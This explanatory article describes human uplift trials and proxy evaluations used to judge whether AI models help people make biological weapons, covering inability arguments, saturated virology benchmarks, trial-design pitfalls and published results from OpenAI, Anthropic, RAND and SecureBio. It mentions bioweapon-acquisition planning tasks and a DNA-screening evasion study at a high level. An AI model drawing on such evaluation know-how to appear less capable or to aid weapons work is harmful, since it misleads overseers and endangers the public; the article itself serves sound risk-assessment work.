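# Human uplift trials as the final test before real-world threat capability

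## What is a human uplift trial, and why does testing come to depend on one?

A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that compares how two groups of people perform the same task, one with access to an AI model and one without. The group with the model is the treatment arm, and the other is the control arm, which usually has only the internet. Uplift is the difference the model makes to human performance, stated as a ratio or as a gap between success rates. Researchers have run similar experiments on AI in teaching and software development. In AI safety, the task relates to a serious threat, most often a biological one, and the trial tests whether a model would help someone carry it out.

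The largest public trial in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups spent eight weeks in a laboratory working on harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

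Human uplift trials take far longer than automated tests, and for several years developers relied mainly on question sets and other tests that a computer can mark. That was reasonable while models did badly on those tests.

### Testing something easier than the attack

A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make and release a pathogen cannot test this by having someone do it. Making and releasing a pathogen is a threat task, the harmful thing a real attacker would have to do from start to finish. Attempting it would be dangerous and probably illegal. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by the Hindustan Times in May 2026, reported that developing the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Similar concerns can limit research that begins on a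 computer. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to see whether they could evade commercial DNA suppliers' screening. The team did not make any of the sequences to check that they worked, because it had heard that others might interpret this as weapons development.

Developers therefore use proxy evaluations, tests that stand in for the threat task. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how to choose one. A red team, meaning testers who take the attacker's part, lists the ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs safe tasks that the model would have to manage if any of those plans were to work. The logic fits in two lines:

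- If a model fails a task that is easier than the threat task and necessary for it, the model would fail the threat task too.
- If the model passes, nothing follows.

A model that fails a test of a basic skill needed for an attack probably can't help much with a real one. A pass may raise suspicion, especially if the test is hard and relevant, but it doesn't establish that the model could help with a real attack. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reached much the same view in 2025 after reviewing the biological tests of eight AI companies. It found that poor scores were a good sign that a model added little risk, but that good scores were "highly ambiguous".

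Developers have built their claims of safety on this reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have used safety cases for years. The simplest kind for an AI model rests on an inability argument, which claims that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that breaks the overall claim into a list of capability "red lines" and has the developer supply evidence that the model has crossed none of them. Goemans and colleagues observed that developers were already relying on inability arguments in practice, often without spelling them out.

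A failed test supports an inability argument only if an attacker would need the skill being tested. One of Anthropic's automated tests measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past suppliers' screening and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model) reports that the model met all the criteria for one of ten target pathogens, well short of the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern. Anthropic was not much reassured, because the automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not. The company plans to drop the test.

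The failure must also reflect a real lack of ability. A model may do badly because it refused to answer or because the testers prompted it poorly. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and it takes effort and skill. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on worked examples of the task before concluding that it cannot do it. To deal with refusals, developers often test a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals. If they test the ordinary version, the result can depend on how they count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down), below the expert baseline of 80%. Many of the lost marks were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability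 lies somewhere between the two figures, so the test doesn't establish whether it falls below the expert baseline.

Finally, the model has to stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as users find better prompts and build better software around it. Clymer and colleagues proposed a margin of safety. Developers would show that the model also fails easier versions of the task, so that a modest improvement after release would not be enough for it to succeed at the real task. They rated this kind of argument strong for weak models and expected it to fail as models improved.

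### Novices and experts

The skills an attacker would need depend on who the attacker is. Developers mostly work with two threat models, or accounts of who might do harm and how. In the novice threat model, someone with little training uses an AI model to produce a weapon that others have made before. In the expert threat model, capable and well-funded people use an AI model to produce something new.

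Anthropic's thresholds follow this division. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons of that kind, so that a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Similarly, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices with known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

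Neither company still makes an inability argument for the novice threat. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 and applies safeguards as if it had. OpenAI also treats GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution. Both still maintain that their models fall short of the expert threshold. OpenAI bases this on four automated tests of biological prediction, where GPT-6 Astra did not reach the company's cutoff on any test. Anthropic has become less sure. In June 2026, it described its CB-2 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

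The level of expertise that should define the threshold is disputed. Anthropic revised its CB-2 definition in 2026, and the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* criticises the change as a weakening. The new wording treats the lack of world-leading specialists as the only barrier that matters, which makes the threshold strictly harder to reach. The critic argues that today's protection comes from many smaller barriers combined, and that a model could erode these without replacing a top virologist.

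### How the easier tests ran out

In biological testing, developers have largely been replacing tests that models had learned to pass. Some of the most common tests were simple knowledge questions, such as the multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Epoch AI likened to a science quiz. Others were closer to laboratory work, such as ProtocolQA, in which test-writers introduce errors into published protocols and the model has to work out what to fix. Epoch AI doubted that this revealed much, since a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

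By 2025 both had largely reached saturation, the point at which models score so high on a proxy evaluation that it can no longer show that they lack a capability. The Virology Capabilities Test was meant to be much harder. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built it from 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Doctoral-level virologists wrote the questions, aiming for practical problems whose answers are not on the internet. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones, so even a question with four statements has sixteen possible answers.

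SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists questions from their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1% with access to the internet. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Models have since scored much higher. The figures below come from slightly different set-ups, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

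| Who took the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22% | OpenAI |
| Novices using AI models | 28% | Hindustan Times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct | 63% | OpenAI |

An inability argument requires a score low enough that a developer could plausibly say the model knows too little to help. OpenAI put that threshold at 31% on this test, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and GPT-6 Astra is far above it at 58%. Epoch AI still listed the test in 2025 as the exception among otherwise saturated ones, but the remaining distance to 100% doesn't matter for an inability argument.

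This extends beyond the most advanced systems. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, scored about the same as the human experts on the text-only questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on a related test about human pathogens.

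Developers also turned to longer tasks, in which a model works as an agent, taking many steps without someone guiding each one. Anthropic uses two "long-form virology" tasks, developed with SecureBio and two other firms, in which the model must design an entire complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic regards an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. The company now considers its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk from models of this class, and supplements them with exercises in which people work with the model.

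OpenAI's position in September 2026 was similar. GPT-6 Astra passed the company's indicative line on three of four novice-level tests, two of which OpenAI may now retire as saturated. On the fourth, an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, it scored 41%, below the expert line of 54%. If an attack required solving those questions, that one failure would be enough to support an inability argument. OpenAI instead kept the High designation and added that further uplift studies in a laboratory "may ultimately change this conclusion".

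### What a trial adds

Once a model has passed the automated tests, it is still an open question whether other people can use its knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that the standard biology tests cover facts and short tasks in a digital setting. These tests don't measure manual skill, or whether a beginner can get a good answer from the model, recognise it as good and act on it.

A trial measures the person and the model together, which can give a different result from testing the model alone. In the table above, novices using models scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored about twice that. The comparison is rough because the novices may have had older models, but there is good reason to expect novices to score somewhat lower than the model they use. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that a user who needs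 a model's help will not know when its advice is bad.

A trial also measures participants over time. In the 2025 laboratory trial, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A wrong choice early on could delay them by days. Separate test questions, however hard, can't reproduce these conditions.

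A trial also supplies a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same people would have managed without the model. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, the usual comparison is with people who have basic internet access, which an attacker would have anyway. The share of this control arm that succeeds is called the base rate, and a success rate means little without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which reports a trial of computer-based biology questions, novices with models answered about 17% correctly, a low score but roughly three times the 5% or so that novices without models managed. For laboratory work, METR notes that experts disagreed widely about how well unaided novices would do until a trial measured it.

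Goemans and colleagues, writing about cyberattacks, concluded that a lack of reliable data from human uplift trials makes an inability argument less credible. They still wanted some automated tests, because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent around a model and let it work largely alone, and an experiment in which people chat with the model would miss that.

### Still a proxy

A trial comes closer to the threat task than any question set, but its participants are volunteers and its tasks are harmless by design. Researchers supply the laboratory and materials, so participants don't have to raise money, buy equipment without attracting attention or hide the work from neighbours and police. Epoch AI warned that a trial may overstate uplift because it is easier than an attack in these respects.

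In other respects, a trial is harder than a real attempt. Eight weeks is short compared with a serious weapons effort, and a student paid to take part is unlikely to be as determined as someone who means to kill. The organisers of the 2025 trial also blocked messaging and email, so participants could not ask a knowledgeable friend for help. Many participants made limited use of the resources they had. According to METR, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment may be what a model needs to diagnose it. All of this could lead a trial to understate how much a model would help a motivated user.

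The two-line logic therefore applies less neatly to a trial than to a simple test. Failure on a proxy rules out success on the threat task only when the proxy is easier in every way that matters, and a trial is easier in some ways and harder in others. Researchers therefore need evidence of how far a trial's results carry over to the threat task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that they score how similar a proxy is to the task of concern, and extend its findings to dissimilar tasks only after proxies have predicted results well on similar ones.

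## How is an uplift trial run, and where can it mislead?

Few people have run a human uplift trial, and some of those who have cannot publish the details. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run one or were running one in the summer of 2025. An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, assigns participants to groups by chance. The interviews covered 16 trials, six on biology and the rest on subjects such as cybersecurity, medicine and software. The smallest trial had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations, so the findings describe academic and nonprofit practice better than that of AI developers.

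Paskov and colleagues drew nine recurring problems and nine possible remedies from the interviews. They sorted the problems by the kind of validity each one threatens:

- Construct validity is the degree to which the tasks, groups and measurements in a trial represent what the organisers want to study.
- Internal validity is the degree to which the organisers can attribute a difference between the arms to the model.
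- External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, places and times.

A trial can have high internal validity and still show little about whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. A perfectly run experiment on whether the chatbot helps students pass a biology quiz would be an example.

### Choosing a threat and a task

Organisers start with a threat model and pick a task that represents part of the attack. Real attackers can choose among many routes, but a trial can cover only one or two. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that organisers have to narrow the options to study anything at all, but that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. For example, a trial of laboratory bench skills would miss the uplift from a model that helps little at the bench but a lot with planning.

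Small decisions about the task can also change what a trial measures. For one long virology task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the organisers gave participants the published paper the task was based on. Finding that paper might have been one of the most useful things a model could do for a novice. Everyone already had it, so the task mostly measured whether a model helps people interpret a paper. The organisers acknowledged that this probably reduced the uplift they could observe.

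For similar reasons, a threefold uplift on written questions is not equivalent to a threefold uplift in a laboratory, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly. It recommends separate measurements of how well people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. Several of Paskov's interviewees wanted organisations to pool their efforts and build shared libraries of tasks. One suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well its task represents the real threat and what each possible result would imply. Agreeing on these implications in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss.

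The organisers also have to define success. If they set the bar so high that almost nobody in either arm reaches it, or so low that almost everyone does, the trial will reveal little about the model. A pilot with a few participants can catch this, and one interviewee suggested adding AI agents as pilot participants to find badly designed tasks cheaply. Even so, the organisers may misjudge the difficulty. In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues added an easier pass mark for a basic skills test on the second day because so few people were passing, and they lowered the threshold for another task after the trial had ended. These changes would be worrying if the researchers had known which arm would benefit, but they made both before learning who had been in which arm.

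### Finding and training the participants

Volunteers stand in for attackers, so a trial's external validity depends partly on how closely they resemble attackers. Suitable people may be expensive even when they are willing to take part. One of Paskov's interviewees wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students, and specialists in a narrow area of biology are even scarcer than lawyers.

Organisers usually design a trial to estimate the model's average effect on participants, but that average can hide a few people whom the model helps a great deal, and the danger may come from them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. A lone novice may gain information and still be unable to do the physical work. An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills, so the same information may help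 it more. A state programme is already capable, so it might gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could have larger consequences.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected very little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. If users in the treatment arm are more skilled, the organisers may attribute to the model an effect that partly comes from skill. They can reduce this risk by testing people's AI skills beforehand and balancing the arms, or by training everyone. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in AI use before assigning them to arms. If they had trained only the treatment arm, they could not have separated the effect of the training from that of the model.

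A few hours of training won't turn a novice into an expert user, however. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the models' best performance. The result is still a fair measure of what those novices could do at the time, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will be able to do with it over the next few years, as they get better at using it. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that trials often conflate the two. A trial of people who are still learning will tend to underestimate that later ability.

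After recruitment, the organisers assign people to arms at random. This tends to even out differences between the arms, including ones nobody thought to measure. Randomisation is less reliable with few participants, so organisers often group people by relevant skills first and randomise within each group. In some trials, each participant works both with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used this design with ten participants, who alternated between the two conditions from task to task. Comparing people with themselves removes many differences in ability, but participants may learn something from a model on one task and use it on the next, which they are supposed to do without AI.

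### What should the control arm have?

Uplift is measured relative to a control arm, so the result depends on what that arm is given. In the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, some control arms had only basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others had human experts or alternative software. The distinction between AI and ordinary software also changes over time. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had code-completion software before they had AI assistants such as Copilot.

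Three controls are especially relevant to a new model: the internet alone, the AI tools of a fixed past year, and the previous model. The invented figures below show how much the choice of control can matter. In each case, 24% of the treatment arm succeeds.

| What the control arm can use | Control arm's success rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4% | 6 |
| Internet and the AI tools of 2023 | 8% | 3 |
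| Internet and the previous model | 20% | 1.2 |

All three ratios are correct, but they answer different questions. An internet-only control shows how much AI helps in total. It suits the question of whether a model makes an attack more feasible than it would be without AI, though fewer and fewer people do without AI. A control with the tools of a fixed year shows how much AI has added since then and gives later trials a common reference point, but the organisers have to keep the old tools running. A control with the previous model shows only what the new release adds, which is useful if people will keep their access to the old model whatever the developer decides.

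Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, ran a comparison of the last kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly. The many zeros suggest that neither model got most novices far in five hours. The trial also found no sign that Beam helped novices more than a model they could already download, which is a narrower claim than Reflection's.

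If developers compare each model only with the one before it, they can miss a large cumulative increase over time. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose five successive models each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.2. Each trial would show a small effect, but the final success rate would be about two and a half times the original. A developer could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference point.

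Developers' thresholds don't always settle which control to use. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that many of these thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the comparison group already has AI. In the example above, the same model could appear well over such a threshold or nowhere near it, depending on the control.

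### Keeping one arm away from AI

A control arm without AI is useful only if its members don't use AI. Contamination occurs when they use it in secret. Spillover occurs when people in the treatment arm pass on what they have learned from the model to the control arm. Anyone with a phone can get a chatbot, and an interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where people in the control group usually have no way to get the drug.

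Contamination usually makes uplift look smaller, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety trial because it makes a model look safer than it is. In the internet-only example above, suppose a quarter of the control arm secretly used the new model and did as well with it as the treatment arm. The control arm's success rate would rise from 4% to 9%, and the risk ratio would fall from 6 to about 2.7.

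Organisers can block AI websites, provide restricted laptops, monitor participants and keep the two arms apart. Some also offer an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay and the researchers can exclude their data. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and on the network, and the arms worked in separate spaces. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but the survey would have missed anyone who used AI without admitting it.

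How participants are paid can affect both whether they cheat and how hard they try. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the organisers logged all AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most participants on the written tasks were staff on hourly pay, with no bonus for doing well. But without a bonus, participants may also have had little reason to try hard. Paying for success would make participants more like attackers, but it would also give the control arm a motive to cheat.

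The clearest example of a control arm becoming hard to maintain comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. The programmers chose the tasks, and each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was forbidden, they could not use any generative AI, including AI code completion, but they could still use search engines, even though some of these use AI in the background.

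Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings. This is a good reason to run trials, since neither the users nor the experts could judge the effect without one. The programmers also followed the restriction on AI reasonably well. The researchers found only three instances of cheating in 54 screen recordings.

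METR began a new version of its trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original, and more than 800 tasks. By then, many programmers relied on AI agents, and METR (2026) reported that more of them were declining to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

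The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI saves the most time. The blogger TFD (2026) found some evidence of this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI sped up the work by an estimated 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. If the programmers also withheld many such tasks, the overall figure is too low.

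Other problems appeared during the work. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals ran from a substantial speedup to a 9% slowdown. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true speedup was probably larger.

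Biological trials avoid part of this problem because the organisers choose the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones on which AI would help most. METR is considering fixed tasks for its future studies too. But people can still refuse to join or drop out. Most trials assign each person to one arm for the whole study, so someone who dislikes working without AI would have to do so for weeks rather than for a few tasks. METR expects this design to discourage even more of the keenest users, who in a biological trial may be the people who would benefit most from a model.

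METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. One of Paskov's interviewees suggested using companies' staged product releases. Researchers could compare people who get access early with people who get it later, and nobody would have to give anything up. That suits studies of ordinary work but not of weapons, since researchers can't wait to see which early users attempt an attack.

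### When the model changes during the trial

Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems and classed only one as specific to systems built on language models. The problem is that a provider can update a model partway through a trial without announcing it, whereas a drug stays the same throughout. An interviewee who was designing a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version.

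If the change reaches everyone in the treatment arm at the same time, the comparison with the control arm can still be fair. But the trial then measures the effect of a changing product, and the organisers can't attribute the result to any one model. If some participants get the new version before others, the treatment arm is no longer receiving the same treatment, which also threatens internal validity.

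Sometimes the organisers add new models during a trial on purpose. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 in week seven of eight and Claude Opus 4.1 in week eight. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Adding new models is realistic, because an attacker would also switch to a better one. But it makes the result harder to use in a safety case, which must make a claim about a particular model.

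The obvious remedy is to keep one model version fixed for the whole trial. A developer testing its own model can do this easily, but outside researchers need the provider's cooperation. The drawback is that the fixed model may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

### Scoring and analysing the results

Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial often don't know whether they received the drug or a placebo. Those with the model may work harder because they expect it to help, and those without it may lose heart. These expectations can also change during the trial. In the 2025 laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less impressed.

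Whether this is a flaw depends partly on what the trial is meant to measure. An attacker with a model would also know that they had one, so any extra confidence is arguably part of the effect. Discouragement in the control arm is harder to defend, because an attacker without AI would not be in a study where they knew other people had been given it. Trials that compare two models can largely avoid the problem by hiding which model each participant is using. Reflection did this by giving both models aliases.

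Graders can remain blind to which arm the work came from in either kind of trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants code names, and two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before anyone assessed them. Blinding is harder with written answers because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying information, shuffling the answers and checking how closely different graders agree. Reflection had only one expert score each plan, so there is no way to know whether another expert would have scored it similarly.

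Before the data come in, the organisers should register a plan that sets out the main outcome, the analysis and the rules for excluding people. Otherwise, they could try several analyses and report the most convenient one, and a developer that hopes to release a model has a reason to prefer some results to others. Researchers can still explore the data later, but the plan lets readers tell which analyses were chosen in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began. They registered their detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, but before they knew who was in which arm.

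The usual rule is to analyse everyone in their randomly assigned arm, including people who drop out or ignore the model. Removing them can undo the balance that randomisation created, because those who leave one arm may differ from those who leave the other. But this analysis measures the effect of offering access to the model, which some people barely use. In the first METR trial, programmers who could use AI did not use it on 16% of the recorded tasks. An attacker who wanted a model's help would presumably use it, so a safety case also needs an estimate of the effect on people who used the model. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting that estimate as a secondary analysis.

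### What the guidelines require and what system cards report

Kelly and colleagues set out 33 guidelines for these trials, based on established practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Many concern the problems above. Researchers should justify their choice of control, fix the model version, track who uses AI and give both arms the same interface apart from the AI itself. They should also share their data and code, and disclose any support from a company whose model they are testing, including free access to it. The guidelines add two principles to the three kinds of validity: the statistics must be strong enough to support the conclusion, and other people must be able to check the work.

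One of the recommendations, a stricter significance threshold, fits safety trials less well. For a new claim that AI has an effect, Kelly and colleagues propose p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to prevent false alarms in a young field. A result meets this threshold if one at least as extreme would occur less than 0.5% of the time when the model made no difference. But in a trial of a dangerous capability, missing a real effect is usually worse than reporting a false one, and a stricter threshold makes a miss more likely unless the trial has many more participants. Kelly and colleagues soften the rule by asking researchers to treat p-values as a matter of degree and always report the size of the effect and its uncertainty. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the guidelines produce better studies, and that smaller teams may struggle to afford to follow them.

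Developers' system cards often leave out much more basic information. One of Paskov's interviewees said it was often hard to tell from them whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, found similar gaps. It lists the statistical methods as "not specified" for a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, and as "none reported" for a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people. For a later Anthropic trial, it lists only descriptive ratios, 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell how precise these ratios are.

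One reason for this is that some details could help an attacker. Reflection's advisers left several key items out of their scoring guide so that the guide would not be hazardous. Companies also protect commercial information, and a rigorous trial can take longer than a release schedule allows. There is also no agreed standard. According to Kelly and colleagues, the STREAM reporting standard excludes trials of this kind, and leading organisations use the word "uplift" differently. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human participants.

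Reflection published every participant's score, the time limit, the one exclusion and a frank list of limitations. This detail doesn't make the trial stronger, since it still had only ten people in each arm, but it lets readers see that one person produced most of the difference between the arms. Readers couldn't have learned that from the averages alone.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some details of a trial than for others. The number of participants, the time they had, the control arm's tools and the model version would seldom help an attacker, and readers can't interpret the result without them. One interviewee proposed giving sensitive material only to vetted reviewers and publishing the rest, with a board of specialists advising on where to draw the line. Hong and colleagues had such a board, which included biosecurity and national security experts and authorised publication.

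## What have trials of planning and question-answering found?

In most published uplift trials on biological threats, participants answer questions or write a plan, and specialists mark the work. These trials involve no laboratory work or dangerous materials, so developers have been able to repeat them as their models improved.

### Early trials found no clear effect

In early 2024, two trials reported no significant uplift from the models of the time. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, asked 36 people, from novices to specialists, to role-play planning a biological attack. Participants worked in teams of three, and each had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots.

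Experts then rated how likely each plan was to work. Teams with chatbot A scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with chatbot B scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plans had serious flaws whether or not a chatbot had helped.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and half were students who had taken some biology. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each half to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and set them tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts marked the answers out of ten. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the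 differences were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The models may still have helped in these trials. The biologists gained almost a full point in accuracy, but with only 25 of them in each arm, OpenAI could not rule out chance. RAND's teams used the public versions of the chatbots and struggled with refusals, so RAND's trial measured the models together with their safeguards. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by giving its biologists a research version of GPT-4 that refused less.

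A model can also make people's answers worse. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked trained biologists who were new to the subject to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Those with a model did slightly worse than those without, although the study was small and the difference was not significant. Some of those with a model had believed false statements from it.

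### Planning how to acquire a weapon

Anthropic began running its own trials to find out whether a model's knowledge was useful in practice. Few other companies were publishing such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it covered, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It omitted OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, presumably because that model was no longer current.

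In May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards, with a web research tool and a mode that lets it reason for longer. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms and gave them no advice on how to use the tools. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

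The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. From these scores, Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated marking scheme. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released, so the released model's uplift may be higher than 1.70 times.

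Before interpreting the scores, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that Anthropic did not treat the result as reassuring. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave significant help to people with basic technical training, and released the model with stricter protections.

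That caution was reasonable given how small the groups were. Anthropic reported a spread of ±13 percentage points for both the control group's score and the Opus 4 group's, but did not say what the spread measured. If these are standard deviations, which describe how much individuals varied, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in the average, the interval would be much wider. Either way, the trial could not establish whether the true uplift was below 2.8.

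Anthropic's ratio also compares average marks, whereas a risk ratio compares success rates. A plan could earn many marks and still be useless, and every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. The Opus 4 group's plans were much closer to complete than the control group's, but the trial doesn't show that Opus 4 made anyone more likely to produce a plan that would work.

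### Eight sets of biology tasks

The largest desk-based estimate of uplift comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Earlier trials had usually tested one model on one kind of task. This study gave novices several leading models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and tested the novices on eight sets of tasks. This was more realistic than restricting them to one model, because an attacker could also compare answers from several.

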